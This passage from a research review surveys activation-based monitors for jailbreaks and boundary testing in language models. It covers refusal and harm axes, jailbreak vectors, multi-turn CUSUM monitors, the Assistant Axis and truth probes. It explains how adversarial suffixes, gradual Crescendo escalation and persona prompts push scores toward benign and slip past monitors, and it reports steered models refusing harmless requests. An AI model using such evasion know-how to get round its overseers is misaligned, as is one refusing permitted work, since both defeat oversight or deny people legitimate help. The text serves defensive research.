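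The effect also holds across models. Scores computed from the Qwen model ranked the outcomes on Llama with an AUROC of 0.172, which suggests that the same requests register as innocuous in different models. Llama Guard, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, ranked successes and failures at chance, with an AUROC of 0.507. A second monitor that fails on different prompts could therefore catch some of what the first one misses.

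The outcome labels came from automated judges. Llama Guard labeled 27 attacks as successful and a Qwen judge labeled 14, but the AUROC of the harmfulness score was 0.220 with either set of labels. The exact size of the reversal is uncertain, but a harm monitor's detection rate on all attacks may not apply to the successful ones.

### The model's tendency to refuse

In the best-known work on refusal, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and computed the difference between the mean activations on the two sets, at every layer and at each chat-template token between the user's message and the reply. From these differences, they chose the one direction per model that best controlled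 refusal when they changed the activations along it, without disturbing other behavior.

Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the direction affects what the model does.

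The training contrast was between harmful and harmless instructions, the same as for a harmfulness axis. The selection step and the experiment that followed are the reasons for calling the result a refusal direction. A developer who fits a difference of means to similar prompts but skips both steps cannot tell how much of the resulting axis concerns refusal.

Arditi and colleagues tested how a jailbreak affects the refusal direction with an adversarial suffix, a string that an attacker appends to a request to prevent a refusal. They added one suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B to 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused. The activations' similarity to the refusal direction dropped to about the level of harmless instructions, but stayed high with random suffixes of the same length. The components that normally contribute most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention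 from the request to the suffix. The experiment covers one suffix on one small model, but if a direction controls refusal, a jailbreak that works should usually lower the activations' similarity to it.

A refusal monitor is therefore badly suited to catching successful jailbreaks. It will mostly flag prompts the model was going to refuse, including benign ones it refuses by mistake. It may still help detect boundary testing, because a user exploring a model's limits triggers many refusals, though an operator could also count refusals in the replies.

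Refusal and harm scores could be more useful together. If a prompt has a high harm score and a low refusal score, the model represents it as harmful but is about to answer it, as in a successful jailbreak. This works only if the harm score stays high during the attack, and the experiments by Ball and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues suggest that it often drops too.

### Danger or register

Some critics argue that the refusal direction tracks register, the style of language that suits a purpose, rather than danger. For example, "Write instructions for picking a lock" is a command, and "A lock opens when its pins line up" is a description. The critics report that turning a command into a description changes the score more than replacing a dangerous object with a harmless one. If the axis measured only register, an attacker could lower the score by rewording a request without changing what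 it asks for.

The criticism is strongest against axes fitted to the opening words of replies, such as "I can't" versus "Of course", because refusals and helpful answers differ in register and an axis can easily pick that up. Arditi and colleagues instead contrasted two groups of instructions, so the difference between commands and descriptions cannot explain why their axis separates the groups. Other differences in style might explain it, such as the punctuation marks that Llorente-Saguer found in one of the same datasets.

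Ball and colleagues' pairs are a better test, because the harmless version keeps most of the words and sentence structure of the harmful one. Adding the resulting axis to the activations still made models refuse harmless questions. ChatGPT may have left traces of its own style in the rewritten questions, but it is hard to see why such traces would cause a refusal. The suffix experiment is also evidence against the critics' view. The instruction's wording stayed the same, but its score dropped with the adversarial suffix and stayed high with random ones.

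The critics' observation can be correct even so, because an axis can respond to register and danger at once. Suppose four prompts have these scores:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Description | −1.5 | −2.5 |

Register accounts for 94% of the variance in these scores and content for 6%, but the harmful version scores one point higher than the harmless one in both registers. A monitor with a threshold of 2 classifies both commands correctly but misses the harmful description. No threshold separates the two harmful prompts from the two harmless ones.

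This can happen whenever the training prompts are all commands, because the fitting then does not penalize the axis for responding to register. Register changes activations a great deal, so even a slight tilt of the axis toward it moves the score a lot. Including both commands and descriptions in each of the harmful and harmless groups remedies this. Register then varies within each group, and the covariance-corrected axis gives less weight to such variation.

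### The presence of a jailbreak

A third kind of axis tracks the jailbreak itself. For each of about a dozen jailbreak types, Ball and colleagues took 282 requests, subtracted the activation of each plain request from that of the same request with the jailbreak, and averaged the differences to get an axis. Because both prompts contain the same request, much of its content cancels, leaving the shift that the jailbreak causes. Any prompt with that type of jailbreak should score high on the axis, whether or not the attack succeeds.

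The vectors for different jailbreak types were fairly similar. On the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, their average cosine similarity ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, whereas unrelated directions would have a similarity near 0. Vectors for happiness and for translating the request into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak, were markedly less similar to the rest.

Ball and colleagues then subtracted a vector made from one type of jailbreak while the model processed previously successful jailbreaks of other types. The average success rate across all the vectors fell from 100% to below 5% on each of the four models. Random vectors of the same length left it between 57% and 71%. Even the vector for adversarial suffixes, which look like gibberish, worked against jailbreaks written in ordinary English.

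The vectors are similar partly because they suppress harmfulness. On three of the four models, they pointed partly against the harmfulness axis. When Ball and colleagues removed that component and repeated the experiment, the jailbreaks succeeded between 30% and 58% of the time on six of the seven models, including three Llama models that are harder to jailbreak. The vectors lost much of their effect but still worked better than random ones. On MPT 7B, removing the component made little difference.

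These results suggest that an axis fitted to known jailbreaks might detect new ones, but they do not establish it. Ball and colleagues used the vectors to change the model's behavior and did not measure how well the vectors separate attacks from ordinary traffic. Strong enough steering along a vector can restore refusal even if attacks and benign prompts have overlapping scores on that vector.

### The success of a jailbreak

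Kirch and colleagues' results on transfer were far less encouraging. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. Their probes predicted fairly well whether an attempt would succeed when the test prompts used methods seen in training.

Kirch and colleagues tested transfer by training linear probes on nine of the ten most successful jailbreak methods and testing them on the tenth, repeating this for each method. Accuracy on the unseen method averaged below 70% for most models and was often worse than guessing. Only Mistral had consistently better results. Small neural networks, which can learn curved boundaries, generally failed to transfer too, so replacing the linear probes with these would not have solved the problem. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt instead of a universal one.

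Both findings can hold, because the two studies compare different groups. Suppose we can write the activation of an attacked prompt as

a = r + s + mⱼ

Here r comes from the request, s is a shift that all jailbreaks share, and mⱼ is a shift specific to method j. Subtracting the activation of the plain request leaves s + mⱼ, the vector that Ball and colleagues computed. If all these vectors have the same length and the method-specific shifts are perpendicular to s and to one another, the cosine similarity between any two vectors equals the fraction of their squared length that comes from s. Similarities of 0.49 to 0.66 would then mean that s accounts for about half to two thirds of the squared length.

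The axis for success runs from the average failed attack to the average successful one. Every attack contains s, so s cancels. If the requests are similar in both groups, what remains is

w = (p₁ − q₁)m₁ + (p₂ − q₂)m₂ + … + (pₖ − qₖ)mₖ

where pⱼ is the share of successes that come from method j and qⱼ is the share of failures. The axis consists entirely of the specific parts of the training methods. A new method has its own specific part, which this axis has no reason to rank correctly. If the new method happens to resemble one that usually failed in training, the probe will do worse than chance.

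The formula also shows how a probe can accurately predict whether known methods will succeed without learning what makes an attack succeed. If two methods are tried equally often, and one works 90% of the time and the other 10%, a probe that only recognizes the method can be right 90% of the time. It would have no basis for predicting whether a third method will work. Success rates did vary widely in the data from Kirch and colleagues. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median method worked 4% of the time and the best one 40%.

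The model is a simplification, since s would not cancel completely if successful attacks contained more of it than failed ones. But it shows how a large shared component could exist despite the poor transfer that Kirch and colleagues found. Their claim that the mechanisms do not overlap is stronger than their experiment supports.

Luo and colleagues tested how well recognizing the jailbreak method predicts whether it succeeds. They trained a new classifier on the same attention measurements, using labels for success, and kept all versions of each request together in either the training or the test set. Its AUROC on the wrapped harmful requests was 0.930, compared with 0.220 for the harmfulness score. A baseline that used only the success rate of each kind of wrapping scored 0.156 lower than the classifier, at about 0.77. Recognizing the method therefore predicts success fairly well, but the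 attention measurements contain further information about success.

When Luo and colleagues left one kind of wrapping out of training, the AUROC on it was 0.875, much better transfer than Kirch and colleagues found on the same model. But all five wrappings are fixed templates, and they may resemble one another more than the ten methods in the earlier study did. On a more varied set of 350 jailbreaks, the same approach reached only 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that saw just the words of the prompt.

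### An axis that predicts success almost perfectly

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures for predicting jailbreak success. It examines how a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, affects the model's resistance to attack. Ordinary instructions unrelated to safety made a large difference. One attack on Llama-2-7B worked 2% of the time with the default setup and 58% of the time when the system prompt described a conscientious personality.

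The axis comes from a logistic regression that separates successful attacks from failed ones. An automated attack put 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-13B under the default setup and each of five personality prompts, and the regression was fitted to the last activation before each of the 300 replies. AUROC was between 0.971 and 0.976 at the three layers tested. The average projection score under each system prompt had a correlation of 0.94 with the attack's success rate.

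Park and colleagues call this a refusal-related axis, but the contrast that defines it is success against failure, and it gives successful attacks the higher scores. Several features of the experiment make the AUROC look better than a monitor could expect:

- The success rates imply only 56 successes, all from one attack on one model.
- The same 50 requests appear under all six system prompts. Park and colleagues used cross-validation that balances successes and failures across the test groups, which does not by itself keep the versions of a request together. A probe could therefore do well by learning which requests tend to succeed.
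- Layer 4 of the model's 40 did almost as well as the later ones. The model has done little processing by then, so the probe may partly be recognizing the request or the system prompt.

When 15 role descriptions that users had shared online replaced the personality prompts, the AUROC of the same axis fell to 0.890 and the correlation to 0.61. A new axis fitted to those descriptions reached an AUROC of 0.943. The original procedure gave an AUROC of 0.908 on Llama-2-7B. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have picked up features of a particular family of prompts.

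The experiment also contains no benign prompts. The AUROC of 0.976 measures how well the axis separates successful attacks from failed ones, not how it would score a request for a cake recipe or a question about Python. An operator would first need another monitor to find the attacks, and could then use the success score to help decide which to stop or review first.

### Many kinds of harm, nearly one direction

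No single axis handles every case, so one option is to use a separate axis for each kind of harm. Shah and colleagues did this for 55 kinds of harm and compared the resulting axes. In all but one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the 55 weight vectors. The axes for employment scams, weapons and racial hatred were nearly parallel.

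If this is right, having 55 axes adds almost nothing to detection, because nearly parallel axes produce scores that rise and fall together. An operator also couldn't use those scores to identify which kind of harm is present. But the design of the study favors this result. Every probe used ten prompts from Alpaca as its harmless group, so anything that distinguishes Alpaca prompts from the harmful collection, including style or format, would pull all 55 axes in the same direction.

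Shah and colleagues also removed each axis from the activations and fitted a new one, which again classified the prompts with high accuracy. They take this as a sign that the harm categories have further structure. But with so few prompts per probe, a second separating direction would probably exist regardless of what the model represents.

Tests on other data support a cautious interpretation. Shah and colleagues tested the 55 probes on harmful requests from HarmBench and on school mathematics problems, flagging a prompt if any probe flagged it. Accuracy averaged across layers was 60% to 65%, depending on which activations the probes read. Guessing would give 50%. Some probes also responded to individual trigger words.

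Subtracting the shared direction from the model's activations reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 94% to 50%, so the direction is somewhat connected to the model's behavior. It is still unclear whether different kinds of harm need different axes. Answering that would require more prompts per category and, for each one, harmless prompts on the same subject.

### Separating the goal from the framing

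Many jailbreaks keep a harmful goal and change only its framing, meaning how the user presents it. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, try to measure the two separately. They used GPT-4.1 to build 6,269 prompts, in which many pairs share a goal but differ in framing, or the reverse. They then trained a small neural network on the activations to produce one output for the goal and one for the framing. Training made the goal outputs more similar for prompts with the same goal, and the framing outputs more similar for prompts with the same framing.

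The detector uses only the framing output. It learns the usual range of framings from about 1,200 benign prompts and flags a new prompt if its framing falls further outside that range than 95% of benign framings are expected to. On eight models, the better version of the detector was 74% to 94% accurate. JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads activations, scored 59% to 75% on the same collection of prompts. Part of this advantage may arise because the network learned to separate goals from framings on that collection.

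The separation is only partial. On Llama-3-8B, goals explained 37% of the variation in the goal output. Framings explained 22% of the variation in the framing output, only slightly more than the 18% that goals explained. Farzam and colleagues deliberately allow some overlap, since not every framing suits every goal. The network is also nonlinear, so its success does not show that goal and framing each have their own axis.

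A detector that relies on framing alone will flag the elaborate framings that novelists, actors and game designers use for harmless purposes, unless its benign examples include enough prompts of that sort. It will also miss a harmful request made in plain words. Combining a framing score with a harm score would address both problems, provided that the framing does not lower the harm score.

### Rules over several concepts

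*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) lets developers write such combinations as explicit rules. It detects small, named components of behavior, called cognitive elements, such as making a threat, pretending to be human or telling someone to click a link. For each element, the researchers collect hundreds of example sentences, prompt the model to revise each one while thinking about the element, and record the activations of the tokens it writes. A classifier learns to recognize all the elements from these activations and can assign several to the same token.

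A rule then combines elements with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a phishing rule fires if the model is creating content and also telling someone to click a link, grant access or give personal information. When a rule fires, the developer can see which elements set it off, which a single harmfulness score would not show. The developer can also change the rule without retraining the classifier.

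Because the classifier follows the tokens the model generates, the rules concern what the model is doing, not how the user persuaded it. The phishing rule should trigger when a jailbreak produces a phishing message, whatever the attack method, but not when the model refuses. However, the alarm can come only after the model has begun to write.

Requiring two elements, each with its own detector, reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. If each detector catches 95% of true cases and fires on 5% of others, and their errors are independent, both will fire on about 90% of true cases and only 0.25% of others. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a confusing passage can cause both detectors to err.

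Rozenfeld and colleagues usually count an element as present if it has appeared anywhere in the conversation. A user who asks for a birthday poem and later for help resetting a password could trigger the phishing rule, because the model has both created content and told someone to click a link. They note that a shorter window is possible, but it could miss an attack spread over many turns.

The harder problem is that innocent behavior can satisfy a rule even when every element is detected correctly. For example, a shop's newsletter that asks readers to click a link to see the new range meets both conditions of the phishing rule. To exclude it, the developer has to add a third condition that phishing messages meet and newsletters don't, such as posing as the reader's bank. But the rule would then miss phishing messages that use some other pretense.

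## Detecting boundary testing over a conversation

A user who tests limits gradually may never send a message that looks alarming by itself. In Crescendo, a well-known attack of this type, the user starts with harmless questions and escalates in small steps until the last request seems like a natural follow-up. A monitor that scores each prompt separately may therefore miss the attack.

### Why the latest message can look harmless

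*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that earlier turns can make an attack harder to detect from activations, even though each activation depends on the whole conversation so far. By the end of a Crescendo conversation, the activations for the harmful reply lay closer to benign data than to harmful data. When the model received only the last message, the activations for the reply formed a separate cluster. The paper's tentative explanation is that no turn contains openly harmful context, so the model stays in the region of activation space where it normally complies.

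Keeping past scores lets a monitor catch some of what the latest score alone misses. Suppose a monitor scores every turn, giving more suspicious turns higher scores, and raises an alarm at 5. The running total in the last column adds each turn's score minus an allowance of 2, and never drops below zero. Statisticians call this rule CUSUM, for cumulative sum.

| Conversation | Scores by turn | Latest | Highest | Net change | Peak running total |
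|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | +3 | 5 |
| Early test, then ordinary questions | 1, 6, 6, 2, 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| One hard benign prompt | 1, 1, 6, 1, 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Attack with low scores throughout | 1, 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The final score flags none of the four conversations. The highest score catches the early test, but it also flags the hard benign prompt and misses the gradual escalation. A running total with an alarm at 4.5 catches the escalation and the early test without flagging the benign prompt. None of the three methods catches the attack whose scores stay low, because those scores provide no evidence to add up.

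Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, built a linear monitor that follows the net change. It protects AI agents that hold private data, such as medical details, from users who try to extract it. After each turn, the system subtracts the previous turn's activation from the current one, and a linear probe w scores the difference. Adding these scores over t turns gives

C = w·(a₁ − a₀) + w·(a₂ − a₁) + … + w·(aₜ − aₜ₋₁) = w·(aₜ − a₀)

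The intermediate activations cancel, so the total depends only on where the conversation started and where it is now, and not on the path between them, as Das and Fioretto acknowledge. If a user pushes the activations toward a violation and then back, the total returns to zero, and only an alarm recorded at the time would show what happened.

In simulated 20-turn insurance conversations, this monitor caught every attack within three turns on each of three models and flagged few benign conversations. The test set held only about 40 conversations. The early detection also suggests that the attacks differed from the benign conversations almost from the start. In a harder test, where the attacks split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts, accuracy passed 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%.

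Results with simulated users may not carry over to real ones. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that reads gradients, which measure how the model's weights would have to change to make a compliant reply more likely. The detector separated 537 jailbreak conversations written by people from 183 synthetic benign chats with an AUROC of 0.98, but the AUROC fell to 0.76 against 2,000 real chats with a similar number of turns. A threshold chosen on the synthetic chats flagged more than 90% of the real ones.

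On the real chats, scoring each message separately and taking the highest score worked better than scoring several messages together, probably because the harmless turns diluted the signal. Against 149 successful Crescendo attacks, even the separate scores were at chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. When the detector scored longer stretches of conversation, it ranked the attacks below ordinary chats.

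The length of a conversation can also make a detector look much better than it is. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) traced the paths of 7,525 Crescendo conversations through text-embedding space, where a vector represents each message's content. The shape of a path predicted attack success with an AUROC of 0.991. But failed attacks ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average, so a classifier could do well by measuring length. When all conversations were cut to six turns, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. The study compares successful attacks with failed ones rather than attackers with ordinary users, but length can affect any score that accumulates over turns in the same way.

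### The Assistant Axis

Another approach is to watch the model's own behavior instead of looking for harm in the user's messages. Training gives a chat model a default character, the helpful assistant, and some jailbreaks work by persuading it to play someone else. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far a model has moved from that default. They built the axis in five steps:

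1. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, with five system prompts that told the model to play each one.
2. The model answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. It also gave 1,200 replies as its normal self.
3. A second language model judged how fully each reply played the role, and the researchers dropped roles with too few convincing replies.
4. They averaged the activations over the tokens of the remaining replies to get a vector for each role and one for the default assistant.
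5. They subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the default assistant's vector.

The result is a difference of means, fitted to replies instead of prompts. A high score means the model is close to its usual character. Lu and colleagues computed this axis for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. At the middle layer of all three models, it had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the direction along which the roles varied most. These models' personas therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

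### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues tracked the score over conversations of up to 15 turns in which three frontier models played the user. Each target model stayed near the assistant end in coding and writing conversations. It drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, although none of the simulated users was attempting a jailbreak.

The score stayed high when users asked for bounded tasks, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions. It fell when they disclosed emotional distress, asked for a particular authorial voice, or pressed the model to reflect on its own workings. One user in the last group complained that the model was still performing an "I'm constrained by my training" routine, which sounds much like boundary testing. But a distressed person or a novelist can also lower the score, so a low score is better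 evidence of the model's state than of the user's purpose.

The finding on coding may not hold for long sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) used the behavior of 23 models to measure persona drift in long coding sessions, one of which lasted 1,242 turns. Drift was common, but its size varied greatly between models.

### How position on the axis relates to harm

Lu and colleagues then tested whether drift predicts harmful replies. In the first turn, a model played one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions. Lower scores in the first turn went with a higher rate of harmful replies in the second (r = −0.39 to −0.52), so the score accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

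Models near the assistant end of the axis rarely gave harmful replies, while models far from it sometimes did, depending on the role they played. For example, "angel" and "demon" lay at similar distances from the assistant, but replies in the demon role were more harmful.

Limiting the activations gave stronger evidence that the axis affects behavior. In a method called activation capping, the system changes an activation h only if its score falls below a floor τ:

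h ← h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one. If the floor is 2 and the score is 0.5, the formula raises the score to 2 and doesn't change the activation in any perpendicular direction. If the score is already above 2, nothing changes. The best floor was the 25th percentile of scores in the role-play data, applied at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%. Capping did not reduce overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the floor using these same tests, so the results may be slightly inflated. Many attacks still succeeded. Without capping, the jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time across the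 three models, and a 60% cut would leave success rates of 26% to 35%.

### When ordinary questions bring the score back

The most recent user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's score on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the score moved from the previous reply. The score therefore mostly reflects what the user has just asked, and it can recover quickly.

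In one conversation with Qwen, the first message told the model to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and the score dropped as the model began supplying unethical information. The score fell further when the user asked about the character's background. It rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and after enough of these requests it returned to the normal range. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, the model refused in half of the repeated runs, though it had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests.

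A normal current score is therefore not evidence that the earlier conversation was normal. The next reply was not reliably safe either, since the model still complied half the time. A monitor that uses the Assistant Axis should at least store the lowest score so far, and perhaps the number of turns spent below some level. Otherwise it has no record of the probing once a user returns to ordinary questions.

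### Evidence that fades before the last token

The same problem can arise within one long prompt. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) trained probes to read the last token of plainly harmful and benign prompts in three open models. The probes detected about 95% of new harmful requests, but far fewer of the same requests wrapped in jailbreak templates. Making the probes up to 16 times wider did not reliably help.

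Taking the highest score at any token is no solution, because it flagged every jailbreak and also every harmless prompt in XSTest. Doda instead modeled how the activations change over the prompt. The method compresses each token's activation to 64 numbers and fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to benign ones. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as switching between a few unobserved states, each of which tends to produce certain values. For a prompt of T tokens with compressed activations z₁ to z_T, the score is

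s = (1/T) × [log p_harm(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_benign(z₁, …, z_T)]

It is positive when the sequence is more typical of harmful prompts. Doda chose the threshold using only the plain training prompts, with no jailbreaks.

| Model | Jailbreaks detected, last token | Jailbreaks detected, sequence model | XSTest false positives, last token | XSTest false positives, sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
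| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The sequence models caught 652 of the 696 jailbreaks that the last-token probes missed (about 94%). In 279 of the missed prompts, Doda could locate the original harmful request, and the probe fired on it in all 279. However, the same probe also fired somewhere in every harmless XSTest prompt, which weakens this evidence.

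The comparison does not show what the sequence models respond to. XSTest prompts are short and plainly worded, so a detector that reacted to the length or style of a jailbreak template would also have done well. Testing the models on harmless prompts with elaborate fictional framings would show whether they do this. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished monitor, and tested it only within single prompts.

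### Risk that appears only in the reply

Some prompts hide their purpose so well that the clearest evidence comes once the model starts to answer. An attacker might write a request in a cipher, which the model has to decode to reply. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) found that the activations for jailbreak prompts overlapped with those for benign prompts but moved toward the harmful region as the model wrote. The shift was almost immediate on Vicuna-7B but took more than 37 tokens on Llama-2-7B.

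TrajGuard scores each activation by its squared distance from the benign average minus its squared distance from the harmful average, with each distance adjusted for how much that group varies. If the two groups had the same covariance, the score would reduce to a projection onto the covariance-corrected axis. TrajGuard smooths the score over recent tokens and eight layers, and pauses the reply if the smoothed score stays high for three steps. The model itself then evaluates the exchange to determine whether the reply should stop.

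Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard against 12 types of attack on four open models. It reduced the average attack success rate from about 65% to 5%, which they report as a 95% defense rate. Cipher attacks were harder to stop, with success falling from 29% to 14%. TrajGuard raised the alarm after 18 to 86 tokens on average, depending on the attack, so the model may already have written something harmful by then.

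TrajGuard's low rate of false alarms depends on its second stage, the model's check. With the check, TrajGuard wrongly stopped 1.0% of benign replies, while the activation score alone would have stopped 18.4%. When the check finds a reply safe, the system resets the score to prevent repeated false alarms. An operator who wanted to detect boundary testing would need to log the alarm before the reset, because several near misses in one conversation could be informative.

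### A drift monitor that rarely raised an alarm

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports the most discouraging result for monitoring across a conversation. The paper tests a monitor based on the CUSUM rule against 6,000 four-turn attacks on six open models. Each attack split a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps. Of the 2,526 attacks that succeeded, 2,220 (87.9%) never triggered an alarm.

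This monitor scored the text of the conversation, not activations, using a keyword scorer in half of the runs and a language model in the other half. The result therefore doesn't measure how a linear axis would perform. Pratap and colleagues pooled the two halves, so it is also unclear how much of the failure came from the keyword scorer.

The monitor raised an alarm on 12.1% of the successful attacks and 15.1% of the failed ones. Pratap and colleagues call the second figure a false-positive rate, but an alarm on a failed attack can be correct. The audit does not show how often the monitor would raise an alarm on harmless users' conversations. It suggests that the monitor, like the harmfulness score that Luo and colleagues tested, was no better at catching successful attacks than failed ones.

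CUSUM detects a change in a stream of scores efficiently, provided that the scores tend to rise once an attack begins. It failed here because each message was polite and seemed harmless, so the scores hardly rose. Activation monitors may have an advantage, because an activation can reflect the whole conversation even when the latest message is innocuous. But the Crescendo results show that an activation's score may move toward the benign side during an attack, in which case CUSUM would fail for the same reason.

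### Missing labels for boundary testing

Nearly all of these detection figures concern attacks, and the same is true for monitors that read text. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, of 0.94 on 14,038 conversations. This is good evidence that a trained classifier can recognize many multi-turn jailbreaks, but it does not measure how well one would recognize a user who is only exploring the limits.

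No public benchmark appears to measure how well activation monitors detect boundary testing. The closest labelled data are the Korean dialogues from Choi and colleagues, who used them to test whether language models could identify a user's purpose. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) labels requests to AI agents as benign, out-of-scope, abusive or malicious, and gives the organization's purpose and the agent's role as context. Some boundary testing would presumably fall under "out-of-scope" or "abusive", but neither label distinguishes a user who is testing the agent from one who has misunderstood its purpose.

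Jailbreak data are easier to label than boundary-testing data because a judge can check whether an attack succeeded. A researcher can give an automated attacker a harmful goal and have the judge check whether the final reply meets it. A user who tests a few limits and then leaves may never receive a harmful reply, so the same check can't be used to label boundary testing in that conversation.

Labels assigned in hindsight can also make a test unfair to the monitor. The first three questions of a gradual attack may be the same ones a chemistry student would ask. Annotators who read to the end will label the attack and the student's conversation differently, but a monitor at the third turn has no basis for telling them apart. In a fair test, annotators would label each turn after reading only the conversation up to that point, and they could answer "unclear". The test would also need real benign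 conversations of similar length, including some with novelists, distressed users and people who are merely curious about AI.

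## What accuracy on TruthfulQA does and does not show

TruthfulQA, a benchmark used in many studies of linear axes, has no labels for jailbreaks or boundary testing. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed it to measure how often language models repeat popular misconceptions. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, and each question has a set of true and a set of false reference answers. For the question of what happens if you smash a mirror, a true answer is that the mirror breaks, and a false one is that you will have seven years of bad luck.

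Researchers can use TruthfulQA in two ways, and a good result means something different in each. They can fit an axis that separates the true answers from the false ones, or they can use the questions alone as harmless prompts and check that a jailbreak monitor does not flag them.

### Telling true answers from false ones

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) tested linear probes on TruthfulQA and three other datasets. Aiersilan joined each question to an answer from the dataset, ran the text through the model once, and fitted a probe to the last token's activation at each layer. Each dataset supplied 400 items, about half of them true, split 70/10/20 into training, validation and test sets. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer, with the layer in brackets.

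| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.914 (13) | 0.904 (16) | 0.915 (19) |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.955 (17) | 0.960 (14) | 0.921 (20) |
| HaluEval (questions with a supporting passage) | 0.998 (15) | 0.998 (18) | 0.997 (19) |
| Simple facts, such as capital cities | 1.000 (32) | 0.998 (18) | 1.000 (17) |

TruthfulQA was the hardest of the four datasets, probably because its false answers imitate mistakes people make. The near-perfect scores on simple facts are less informative about practical use. Servedio (2025) criticizes earlier work on truth in activations for relying on unrealistic synthetic datasets of this sort.

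Despite an AUROC of 0.91, the probes misclassified 17% to 20% of the TruthfulQA answers at the default threshold. The test set had only about 80 answers, so chance would typically shift the AUROC by about 0.03 in either direction, and the differences between the three models are not meaningful.

Aiersilan also appears to have chosen the layer with the best test score, which can greatly inflate accuracy. *Representation Engineering* (2023), an early study of reading concepts from directions, used an axis to pick answers to TruthfulQA questions. In one version of the experiment on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat, accuracy was 54% with a layer chosen on validation data and 64% with the layer that scored best on the test.

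Label errors limit how well a truth axis can score. Lin and colleagues asked two outside researchers to check samples of the questions, and the researchers disagreed with 6% to 7% of the reference answers, though some of these disagreements were probably the researchers' own mistakes. If 6% of the labels in each group were wrong, an axis that tracked truth perfectly would have an AUROC of only about 0.94.

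A perfect score on TruthfulQA should therefore raise suspicion. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for four of five models, in one case from the first layer. But that study trained models on incorrect responses to create artificial dishonesty. Its probes may have detected the effects of that training, so the score is weak evidence of how ordinary models represent true and false answers.

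### Why answers to one question must stay together

Aiersilan balanced true and false answers across the training and test sets but does not mention keeping all the answers to each question in the same set. Suppose the question about breaking a mirror has three true answers, each a different wording of the claim that your luck does not change. If two are in the training set and one is in the test set, a probe can classify the third correctly because it resembles the other two. That resemblance would not help the probe classify answers to a question about vaccines.

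Splitting a question's answers between the training and test sets can also make a probe look worse than it is. Aiersilan used one true and one false answer per question. If the true answer about the mirror is in the training set and the false one is in the test set, a probe that has learned to associate mirrors with truth will get the test answer wrong. The TruthfulQA scores could therefore be too low. The scores on simple facts are more likely to be too high. Aiersilan lists only 78 underlying facts for 400 statements, so many facts must appear more than once, and a random split would put the same fact in both sets.

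Keeping all the answers to a question on the same side of the split avoids both problems. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) does this by keeping each pair of true and false statements together, and also measures how much choosing the best layer inflates the score. Vicidomini randomly swapped the labels within 45 pairs, so there was nothing left to learn, and reran the whole procedure. The best layer still had an average AUROC of 0.588.

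### One axis for many kinds of truth

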